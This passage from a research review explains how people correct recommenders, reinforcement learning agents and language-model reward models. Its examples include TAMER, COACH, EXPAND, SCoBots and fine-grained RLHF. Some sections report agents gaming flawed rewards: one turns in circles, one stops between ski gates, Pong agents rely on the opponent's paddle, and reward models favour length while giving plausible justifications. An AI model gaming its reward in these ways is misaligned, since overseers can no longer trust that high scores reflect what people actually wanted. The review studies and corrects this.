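| Ratings of recommended films only | 25.3% | 36.8% | 48.4% |
| Pairs with one explanatory film | 50.6% | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| Pairs with five explanatory films | 48.0% | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Pairs with five dissimilar films | 45.3% | 50.4% | 56.0% |
| Ratings and five explanatory films | 53.3% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
| Ratings and five dissimilar films | 45.3% | 48.8% | 57.2% |

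Feedback on pairs did much better than ratings alone, even with only one pair per recommendation, so the gain doesn't come simply from asking more questions. The results for books were similar. With ratings alone, students liked 33.6% of the top five books. They liked 52.8% with one explanatory book per recommendation and 60.0% with five.

The comparison put ratings at a disadvantage, however. The network can't store a dislike of a single film, so the system discarded those dislikes but used dislikes of pairs. The random walk also followed links between similar items 90% of the time, and only feedback on pairs changes those links. The version that used only ratings also ranked its films badly. Students liked 48.4% of its top ten but only 25.3% of its top three, so shuffling the ten would, on average, have put more films they liked in the top three.

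Ghazimatin and Saha Roy conclude that using explanatory items is essential, but the film results support this only weakly. Without ratings, users liked 51.2% of the top five recommendations when explanatory films were used and 50.4% when dissimilar ones were used. With ratings, the difference was 5.6 percentage points. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking about similarity, whichever films are used.

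### Editing news profiles and steering a radio station

Alice can't read the vector that ELIXIR learns about her. A scrutable user model is a record of a person's tastes that the person can read and edit. Educational software had already used such open models successfully when *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tried them on news. Its website, YourNews, built a profile for each news topic from the 100 most important words in the articles a person had read. The site displayed words with more weight in larger type. People could remove a word with one click or add their own, and the recommendations changed immediately.

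An earlier study found that editing improved poor profiles but usually harmed good ones. Its participants saw the effects of their edits only after a considerable delay. Ahn and colleagues expected immediate feedback to solve this problem by letting people notice and reverse bad edits. They asked ten graduate students to collect articles for reports on school shootings and food contamination. Over two sessions, each student used the editable profile for one topic and an otherwise identical system with a hidden profile for the other.

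The students preferred the transparent system and trusted it more. But *Explicit vs. implicit data for news personalization* (2007), a blog post about the study, quotes the finding that every objective measure was lower on average with the editable profile, including the quality of the recommendations and of the articles the students collected. The study had only ten students, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

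In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether people steer a recommender better if they know how it works. They built AuPair, an internet radio service with more than 36,000 songs. Listeners could rate a song, say it was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer garage rock or never play music from the 1980s. All 62 participants received a 15-minute introduction to the controls. About half received another 15 minutes on how the program worked, including how it judged artists to be similar and where its descriptions of music came from. Everyone then used AuPair as they liked over five days.

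The extra lesson clearly improved understanding, and the advantage lasted until the end of the study. Listeners without the lesson understood the service no better after using it for five days, although they had become more confident that they understood it. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the music.

Listeners whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the stations had been worth the effort. They were also somewhat more satisfied, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The improvement explained only about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. Because the experimenters did not control how much each listener's understanding improved, a keen interest in music might have led people both to learn more and to enjoy their stations. Some listeners were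 unhappy because the library lacked the music they wanted, which correcting the recommender could not fix.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether control helps. In the news study, Ahn and colleagues compared an editable profile with a hidden one. All of the radio listeners could steer their stations, so the radio study can't show whether steering was better than leaving the recommender alone. Ahn and colleagues also checked articles against an assigned topic, while the radio listeners reported on their own taste, on which they are the only authority. People in the news study liked having control too, so that study would have looked like a success if it had measured only their opinions.

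The kind of edit may also have mattered, because a listener who asks for more energetic songs can easily imagine the result, whereas a reader who deletes one of 100 weighted words has to guess how the rest will rank thousands of articles. The amount of other information probably matters too, which would explain why edits in the earlier news study improved poor profiles and harmed good ones.

### Profiles written in sentences

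Full sentences are easier to edit sensibly than a cloud of keywords. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposes that recommenders represent people by a text short and clear enough for them to review and edit. One program would write the text from the person's history, and another would recommend items based only on that text, so the text would work like a concept bottleneck. If the recommender also used the viewing history directly, a person could delete "enjoys horror" and keep getting horror films.

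According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies have found recommendations based on written profiles to be about as accurate as those from existing systems, and sometimes more accurate. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) describes competitive or better results for people with little history, for whom a few written sentences are most valuable because the system has little else to use.

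Written profiles can still leave out many of a person's preferences. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) used a language model to write profiles from people's reviews. The average rating in those reviews was 4 out of 5, so nearly all the profiles contained only likes. They also missed preferences that people rarely mention in reviews. A person could add "no gore" to such a profile, but the recommender would have been trained on few examples of dislikes.

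Later systems differ in what people can edit. LACE, which Mysore and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets people select or deselect concepts in a profile instead of rewriting sentences. *TEARS* (2024) uses an editable written summary and tests three kinds of edit: correcting a badly wrong profile, adjusting a detail, and using the summary as a one-time instruction. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024) explains that TEARS is trained to align the summary's vector with one computed from the person's history. Because the tests simulate the edits, they measure whether recommendations respond to changes in the text but don't show whether people would make changes that help them.

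*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) adds an editable text profile to seven standard recommenders, using clothing pictures, film trailers and music. The recommenders kept most of their original ranking quality, and edits to the profile, including statements of dislike, moved the recommendations in the intended direction. Getting recommenders to respond to edits therefore no longer seems to be the main technical obstacle, at least in simulations.

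A profile that people recognise as their own may still give poor recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well people thought a profile represented them and how well it worked for recommendation. This resembles the gap between plausible and faithful explanations. People naturally correct the sentences that sound wrong to them, but those may not be the ones that cause bad recommendations.

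### Instagram's list of interests

Instagram now offers ordinary users a readable, editable profile called Your Algorithm. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, the company began testing it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025. It reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) describes an AI-written summary of a person's interests, in which people can boost or mute topics and add very specific ones. However, people can't use it to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

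Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the system behind it, which Meta also uses on Facebook. A language model suggests interests based on a person's recent activity. The system keeps the interests supported by at least three events in the person's history and shows the person some of them. It stores the person's own additions and removals separately so that later guesses can't overwrite them. When someone adds "painting", the system searches for matching videos, raises their ranking and reserves a few places for them near the top of the feed. The recommender also uses other inputs, so people can see and edit only part of what determines their feed.

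In Meta's tests, 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests and judged about 88.5% accurate. Their reasons for rejecting the others show why what people watch is an imperfect guide to what they like. In 41% of these cases, they had viewed such content without being interested in it, and in 29% their interest had been temporary. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) found a similar gap in a survey of thousands of people on a video platform. More than 80% said an AI-written label closely matched a group of videos they had watched, but only 71% had a strong interest in seeing more.

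Edits change what people see. On average, users who added interests received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of them. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, but in a randomised experiment, removing all the special mechanisms for added interests lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. The search for extra videos accounted for 13.7 points, the reserved places for 11.1 and the higher ranking for 8.7, although these shares depend on the order in which Meta removed the mechanisms. Removing an interest works less completely. An additional filter made unwanted interests reappear 11.8% less often, so the existing filter was letting some through.

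People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often, and spent 10% less time on them. These comparisons are between different videos, so they don't show what the control caused, but they suggest a conflict between what people ask for and what holds their attention. A company that judged the control by viewing time might conclude that it makes recommendations worse.

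### Do the controls on other platforms work?

Meta's figures come from tests of its own product. Most other platforms let people control individual items, follows or topics that the service defines, and outsiders have examined some of these controls. The title of a 2022 Mozilla Foundation report by Ricks and McCrosky calls YouTube's user controls ineffective.

European law now requires outside audits of large platforms, but these can be superficial. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares how auditors examined the options that let people change their recommender settings. YouTube's auditors said they had compared the recommendations before and after changing the options. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram said they had checked whether the options were available and easy to reach, a test that an option that did nothing could pass.

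*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. The researchers ran automated TikTok accounts and found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, which let them compare different reactions from the same starting point. In one test, accounts with a history of watching cooking videos each scrolled through 200 more videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed if the account kept watching it, 16% if it skipped it, and 4.75% if it marked each cooking video "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history.

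About ten presses of a dislike button were enough to remove a topic, because the accounts rejected every cooking video and nothing else, and this repetition revealed the reason. A person who dislikes one video for its topic, another for its presenter and a third for its music would give a much less clear signal about why, so correcting explanations may still help. The button is also hard to find, since people have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

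Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the rejected topic again, repeating this five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The topic returned in eleven of the fifteen runs for accounts that had only skipped it, compared with five of the fifteen for accounts that had used the button. The result may not last, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and remain valid only for a short time.

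On TikTok, later viewing can override a dislike, so a topic someone rejected may return. This can suit people who have changed their minds, but someone trying to give up betting may not want one lapse to undo their earlier choice. Instagram's system is designed to keep a removal until the person reverses it, which is safer for someone trying to stop, provided that the filter works.

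## How do explanations help people teach reinforcement learning agents?

A person who rejects a film recommendation judges a single choice, whereas a reinforcement learning agent makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next, and the reward may arrive much later. People watching an agent can often see that something has gone wrong, even if they couldn't write a formula for the reward or control the agent themselves. Several methods therefore let agents learn from people's simple reactions, without asking for reasons. Explanations are worth collecting only if they improve on these methods.

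### Praise, scolding and comparisons

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) let people train an agent by praising or scolding it as it acts. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict the person's reaction *H*(*s*, *a*) to each action *a* in each situation *s*, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reaction. Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards, but TAMER considers only the next reaction, on the assumption that people already take long-term consequences into account when they react. The agent needs no other reward. In a Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone told people that they would practise for about 10 minutes and then train the agent for about 15.

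TAMER also assumes that people's judgment of an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that this is false. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green ones. In the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took an unnecessarily long detour and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50, and on average they rated the first step of the third round positively only if the dog had improved. The average was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

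MacGlashan and colleagues built this pattern into a method called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*Q* is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and then follows its current policy. *V* is the expected total if it also lets that policy choose the current action. Suppose a warehouse robot approaches a harmless shadow, and the expected totals are 2 for stopping, 5 for slowing down and 8 for driving on. While the robot nearly always stops, *V* is about 2, so slowing down has an advantage of about 3 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always drives on, *V* is about 8, so slowing down has an advantage of about −3. The advantage of driving on is then close to zero, so the trainer can stop praising the robot for it. COACH makes an action more or less likely in proportion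 to the feedback.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that combined simpler behaviours. Praise could also make TAMER unlearn an action. After many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, it predicted a high reward for staying. A single later reward was smaller than predicted, which lowered the prediction, and the robot drove off. These results come from one trainer who knew how both methods worked. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can also behave sub-optimally, even when the feedback does measure advantage, and proved that a modified version converges (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021).

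People can also compare two examples of behaviour instead of rating one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The answers trained a reward model, a model that scores behaviour, and its scores then served as the reward for the agent. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the reward model gives the first clip a probability of

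exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

of being the one the person prefers. With totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made more probable. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

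Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Depending on the task, their answers ranged from half as efficient as a simulated user's to equally efficient, and on one task they were better. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method was also useful where nobody had a formula for the reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

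### Which action, and which part of the scene?

Suppose the warehouse robot brakes at the shadow, swerves and scrapes a shelf, and a person presses "bad". The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and people typically react to an event 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after it happens. That 0.6-second window contains about 18 decisions, and the person could have objected to any of them. Researchers call the problem of working out which one the credit assignment problem.

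TAMER divides the feedback among the recent actions. COACH keeps a running record of actions in which older ones count for less, and the trainer can choose how quickly their weight fades. With the setting that MacGlashan and colleagues used for ordinary praise and criticism, an action's weight halves about every 0.45 seconds. With the setting for strong praise, it takes nearly four minutes to halve, so one signal can reward a long sequence of behaviour. Both methods assign feedback to actions by timing alone, without any information about what the person had in mind.

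Comparisons leave the same gap, because the formula uses only the total reward for each clip. A reward model could give three moments in a clip rewards of 0, 2 and 0, or of 1, 0 and 1, and both would fit the comparison equally well. Further comparisons can distinguish between these possibilities, but they take more work. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that accepts comparisons of single moments as well as whole sequences, because single moments can be easier to judge and provide a richer training signal. But Christiano and colleagues found that, on the robotics tasks, they would have needed considerably more comparisons of single frames than of clips to get the same results. People also took a while to understand what was happening in even a very short clip.

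Even with perfectly timed feedback, the robot could tell only that the person objected to the braking, not which part of the scene mattered. It could learn not to brake near shadows, near shelves or at that speed. It could also learn to brake less in general, which would be dangerous when the dark shape on the floor is a person. The clerk's labels in the housing office also didn't show which part of a message mattered, but each label at least applied to a single message.

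### Marking what matters in the picture

One solution is to ask people for the missing reason. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces EXPAND, a method in which a person judges an action and marks the parts of the picture that matter for it. In the paper's example, a trainer approves of a car's braking and points to the stop sign. The trainer can do this without knowing the best steering angle.

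EXPAND works as follows.

1. The agent plays several rounds and learns from the ordinary reward.
2. The program replays a recent round. The person marks actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the relevant objects, or removes boxes that an object detector has drawn automatically.
3. The program makes five copies of each marked picture, blurring everything outside the boxes by a different amount in each.
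4. The agent learns from the judgements on both the original pictures and the copies.

The fourth step adds two terms to the loss. The first concerns the judgement. If the person called an action good, the loss is the difference between the *Q*-value of the agent's preferred action and that of the praised action. If the person called the agent's preferred action bad, the loss pushes its *Q*-value to at least 0.05 below that of the best alternative. For example, if braking has a value of 0.6 and driving on has 0.5, a "bad" for braking adds 0.6 − (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.15 to the loss. The second term is the average of

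|*Q*(original picture, *a*) − *Q*(blurred picture, *a*)|

over all actions and copies. It penalises the agent if blurring the background changes its estimates. Like Teso and Kersting's counterexamples, the copies turn a comment into training data, but the person marks what should count instead of what should not.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games. In most experiments, an already trained agent supplied the judgements and hand-written rules marked the relevant objects. EXPAND learned a nearly optimal policy in the taxi game and in Pong with 35% less experience and feedback than methods that used only the judgements. In the driving game Enduro, it consistently scored over 60 after 80,000 steps, while a version of TAMER needed 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent trained without the marked objects.

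Blurring or cropping whole pictures, without regard to the marked regions, did not help and sometimes made the agents worse, so the benefit came from the marked regions and not just from having more pictures. Guan and colleagues also tried training the agent's heat maps to match the marked regions, much as other researchers had done with image classifiers, but this failed in all five games. They suggest that matching the regions conflicted with earning reward, and that reinforcement learning may be too unstable for a penalty for mismatches. However, they adapted this competing method themselves, so a better version might work.

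In the only test with people, three graduate students trained agents to play Enduro for at most 30 minutes per agent. Those who only judged actions gave an average of 2,405 judgements, and those who also marked objects gave 2,026. The agents trained with marked objects performed clearly better. Marking objects therefore seems to have been worth the time, but the object detector did much of the drawing of boxes. It would help less in a warehouse with unfamiliar objects than in a game with a handful of cars.

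### Explaining what is wrong with a sequence of actions

Marking a region works when a person objects to a single moment. Other objections concern a pattern over time, such as a car changing lanes too often. Each lane change may be fine by itself, so labeling one "bad" or drawing a box around the car would not express the complaint.

In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) present ITERS, a method for correcting unwanted patterns in an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent's reward function is faulty, so the person's feedback contradicts the reward. After some training, the program shows the person the ten rounds that earned the most reward, because a flaw in the reward is likely to appear in high-scoring behaviour. The person marks the start and end of an unwanted sequence and gives one of three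 kinds of reason: a feature of the situation, such as speed; the actions themselves; or a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".

The program then makes 10,000 variations of the sequence, keeping whatever the person named and randomising everything else. A neural network trains on these variations to predict, for any sequence, how often the person has marked similar ones, and the agent receives a penalty proportional to the prediction. The person reviews the next version of the agent, and the penalty grows if they mark the same behaviour again. A constant λ sets the weight of the penalties relative to the original reward.

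The table describes the three test tasks. The last column gives the average number of sequences the user marked over all of training, with the best value of λ.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Reason given | Sequences marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on a small grid | No cost for turning on the spot | Four turning actions in a row | 3 |
| Drive on a motorway | No cost for changing lanes | The car's sideways position | 123 |
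| Keep a shop in stock | No cost for deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4 |

In the first task, the agent gained one point at the goal, lost one point for each step forward, and lost nothing for turning. Taking four steps to the goal would lose it three points overall, so the uncorrected agent just turned in circles. With ITERS, this agent and the one in the shop performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. On the motorway, the agent came to change lanes only as often as one trained on the correct reward. The motorway task needed much more feedback because a car can change lanes too often in many different ways, with other cars in many different positions.

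A simulated user gave all of this feedback and never made a mistake. Gajcin and colleagues also didn't run ITERS without the reasons, so their results show that the whole system can repair a faulty reward but not how much the reasons contributed. The reasons matter in principle because they determine what the program keeps when it makes its variations. But they can also make the penalty apply too broadly. If a person objects to a car's sideways movement, the program randomises the surrounding traffic, and the penalty may then apply to a lane change that avoids a crash.

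### Saying what would have been better

In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021), a trainer who judges an action negatively can also give one of two kinds of counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under different conditions. The first kind names a better action, such as "here, turning left would have been better". The second names a situation in which the agent's action would have been right, such as "driving forward would be good if the path were clear".

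A negative judgement normally teaches TAMER only that *H*(*s*, *a*) should be low. A counterfactual also teaches it that *H* should be high for the alternative. A third term in the loss makes the network represent the two cases differently, which should help it learn which difference between them matters.

Karalus and Lindner tested this on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a small maze-like world. A trained agent acted as the teacher. Agents that received better actions learned faster than agents trained with plain TAMER, especially early on, even when the researchers made some of the feedback random. Agents that received alternative situations improved less and in some tasks struggled to match plain TAMER. Correct but unrelated examples helped less than counterfactuals, so the gain did not come only from the extra data.

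Naming a better action explains less than naming a situation in which the agent's action would be right. The first is close to correcting the answer, as when the clerk refiles a message, while the second comes closer to giving a reason because it indicates what the action should depend on. The results therefore favour the statement that explains less. This may be because the agent can use a better action the next time it reaches the same situation, but may not have learned how to reach the alternative situation. Karalus and Lindner did not measure how much effort either statement would take a person, and people might find it hard to describe a full alternative situation to a program.

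### Explanations from the agent

In all of these methods, the person sees what the agent does but not why, so they may spend time explaining things the agent already handles well.

Some systems help people look for faults in an agent without changing it. *ASQ-IT* (2025) lets a person describe a pattern of behaviour over time and then shows video clips in which it occurs. Someone could use such a system to find moments when the warehouse robot stops shortly after its path becomes clear. *Interactive Explanations* (2021), by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, also lets people correct the agent. The agent explains its behaviour in sentences built from templates, and the user creates a "policy patch" that changes the behaviour to fit their intentions. Templates limit what either side can express, but they avoid the need to interpret free text.

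*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation helps people find the cause of a failure. In its example, a household robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. When its owner asks for a glass mug, the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner might blame the table or the position of the mug, but the robot failed because the mug was glass.

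The system asks the owner to demonstrate the task once. It then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as the owner did. Formally, it minimises the number of changed properties, such as colours and shapes, on the condition that at every step *t*

|*a*ₜ(robot in the changed scene) − *a*ₜ(owner)| < ε,

where ε is the largest difference that still counts as the same action. In the example, the robot succeeds once the mug is ceramic. The system shows the owner this imagined success next to the real failure and asks whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, it makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of every material and trains the robot on them. If the owner considers the glass object a cup and wanted a mug, the material does matter, and the system leaves it alone.

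Twenty people, few of whom had worked with machine learning, used this approach in two simple navigation worlds and a simulation of a robot arm. For each of 12 failures, they watched the failed behaviour and named the property they thought had caused it, then saw the counterfactual and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in all three settings. The improvement was largest with the robot arm, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. When the changed property mattered to the task, people correctly said so 79% of the time, so they didn't dismiss whatever the system showed them.

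This study provides better evidence about people than most studies of agents do, but it has several weaknesses. Peng and colleagues call it a comparison between groups, but in the procedure they describe, the same people answered twice, so a second look at the failure may have contributed to the improvement. The counterfactual also nearly reveals the answer, since it shows the robot succeeding after a single property has changed. That is a legitimate way to help, but it requires a program that can recognise and edit every relevant property of a scene. A program also supplied the demonstrations, rather than the participants.

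Peng and colleagues also found that better answers led to better policies after retraining. They based the retraining on each group's accuracy rather than on each person's answers. The training copies varied the correct property as often as people in the group had identified it, and varied properties at random otherwise. The result shows the value of a more accurate diagnosis, but not what would happen if one owner corrected one robot. The policies also learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, though the same kind of diagnosis could apply to either.

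### The Pong agent that ignored the ball

An explanation can reveal a fault in an agent, as happened with the video game Pong. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the opponent misses it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents could play well while relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

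Delfosse and colleagues made the discovery with agents called SCoBots, which apply the idea of a concept bottleneck to reinforcement learning. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. It then calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. Finally, a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, turns these relations into an action. Decision trees are difficult to train with the usual methods, so the researchers first trained a small neural network and then fitted a tree to imitate it. The tree itself plays the game, so a person can follow the path through it to see the actual steps behind an action.

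When they read the path for a moment in Pong, it depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and almost not at all on the ball. They then found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights had a correlation of 0.996. Because the ball flickers on the screen, the opponent's paddle may also be the more reliable guide. An agent that copies the opponent's height will usually be in the right place to return the ball.

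To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while letting it play as before. This should have made little difference to agents that followed the ball, but the SCoBots dropped to the level of random play. Ordinary agents that used a convolutional network on the screen images did too, which suggests that they had learned the same shortcut. The shortcut was not apparent from their normal scores, which averaged 16.4 points for the ordinary agents and 17.2 for the SCoBots, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play.

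Heat maps had not revealed it either. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looks sensible, since a good player watches the opponent to aim the ball past it. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps may be unfaithful or too coarse. Coarseness alone is enough to explain this case, because the maps showed that the opponent's paddle mattered but not that the agents were using it to locate the ball.

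The same difficulty affects feedback from people. When Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on Pong, their simulated teacher marked both paddles and the ball as relevant. The program therefore never blurred the opponent's paddle, and the marks would not have discouraged an agent from following it. The marks were reasonable, but this shortcut depends on the relation between two relevant objects, which a box around each can't express.

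Delfosse and colleagues corrected the agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. The new agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play when the opponent was invisible. The second result is almost guaranteed, because hiding the opponent can't affect the choices of an agent that never receives information about it. The normal score is more informative because it shows that the agent could find another way to win, in this case with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. As with the sugar beet leaves, removing a shortcut only works if the remaining information is good enough.

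Removing an object can take away information the agent needs, since an agent that can't see its opponent can't aim away from it. Delfosse and colleagues also tried a gentler correction, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. With this reward, an agent at the start of training won a point about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230, and the trained agents did not rely on the opponent. The researchers made all of these corrections themselves and did not test whether other people could read the trees or find the fault. They also took the objects' positions from the game's memory, whereas a robot would have to recognise objects from camera images.

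Correcting an agent through rewards can have side effects. In a skiing game, agents receive most of their reward at the end, according to how many gates they have passed, and they do very badly because they can't connect that reward to earlier turns. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's distance from the two flags of the next gate, but the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. It skied down the slope only after they added a second reward, for speed. Its score then rose from about −23,000 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player.

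## How do explanations enter the human feedback that trains language models?

Developers train chatbots with much the same method that taught a simulated robot to do backflips. People compare a chatbot's answers to the same request, rather than video clips of a robot, and developers use their choices to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly more often, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

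Suppose the housing association uses a language model to draft replies to tenants. One draft about the broken lift apologises, runs to three paragraphs and gives the date of the repair. The other is two lines long and gives no date. The clerk chooses the first draft because of the date, but the recorded choice is equally good evidence of a preference for apologies or for length. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that the standard reward model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible cause of the choice. Most people, however, would guess that a student who chose Brown University over Penn State cared about small classes, not alphabetical order. If drafts with dates also tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, a shortcut like the tenant's address.

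People can give reasons for their choices and get help making them. Developers can also look for the reasons behind choices people have already made.

### Marking the errors in an answer

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark errors in a small language model's answers instead of choosing between them. The model had answered factual questions using passages of text. The workers marked phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and sentences that were false or unsupported by the passages. They also noted whether each answer left out information.

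Three reward models were trained on these marks, one for each type of error. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, the factual model does the same for each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. Training multiplies their scores by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. In one example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer wrongly claims that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence is relevant but false, so it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while the second scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A standard reward model would give the whole answer one score, which would not show which sentence was wrong. The marks therefore solve part of the credit assignment problem that arose with the braking robot.

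This is one of the few studies in the field that compare two kinds of feedback at equal effort. The workers who marked errors also compared four answers to each question, and each task took about six minutes per question. Wu and colleagues then trained one language model on each kind of feedback and had the workers examine answers to 200 new questions. The model trained on marked errors made fewer factual and relevance errors than the model trained on comparisons. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The model trained on comparisons made more relevance errors than it had before reinforcement learning.

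The workers checked for the same three types of error that the marks had trained the model to avoid, which favours that model. When they judged overall quality, they preferred it in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the other model in 24.5% (49 answers), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Knowing where an error is seems to help by itself. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used an existing program that detects toxic language, without new human feedback, to score either each sentence or the whole text. Scoring whole texts reduced a language model's toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and scoring sentences reduced it to 0.081, as measured by the same program.

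Separate reward models also let developers decide how much each type of error matters, but the aims conflict. Raising the weight of relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a third and lowered the share of sentences that the factual model accepted from 86% to 76%. Without the factual model, the language model tended to answer directly without using the passages and to produce false information.

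### Reasons written in words

The clerk could also write "the first draft gives a date" next to the choice. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, describe a way to train on such reasons. They start from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let *y*₁ be the preferred answer to a request *x*, *y*₂ the rejected one and *r* the written reason. The loss is

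−log σ(βΔ) − γ log π(*r* | *x*, *y*₁ preferred to *y*₂),

where π is the probability that the language model assigns to a text. Δ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and σ converts βΔ into a probability. The first term is the usual loss for comparisons. The second falls as the model gets better at producing the reason for a choice, and γ sets how much this counts.

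Training with reasons needed as little as a third of the data to match training without them. With equal data, adding reasons raised the model's win rate against an earlier version by 8% to 9%. However, a language model wrote these reasons after seeing each pair of answers and being told which one people had preferred. Its explanation might differ from a person's actual reason, and training would then reinforce the wrong one. The experiments show that plausible reasons can make training more efficient, but not how much people's own reasons would help.

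*RationalRewards* (2026) describes 80,000 pairs of images that came with people's preferences but no explanations. A language model that can process images wrote the explanations, and about 72% of them passed a test for consistency with the recorded preference. Even an explanation that passed may not be the person's own reason.

Some reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. If training rewards only the verdict, such a model can rely on length and then justify its choice with sensible-sounding criteria. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, try to prevent this. Their reward model lists the differences between two answers, separates those that matter from those that don't, turns the important ones into criteria, applies these to both answers and then picks a winner. Its reward during training is

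*R* = *V* × (1/*K*) Σ *s*.

*V* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. *K* is the number of reference reasons, and each *s* measures how well one of the model's reasons matches a reference reason. With four reference reasons and two matches that score 1 and 0.5, a right verdict earns 1.5/4 = 0.375. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons. The model can't gain by listing dozens of differences, because the program counts at most *K* of its claims.

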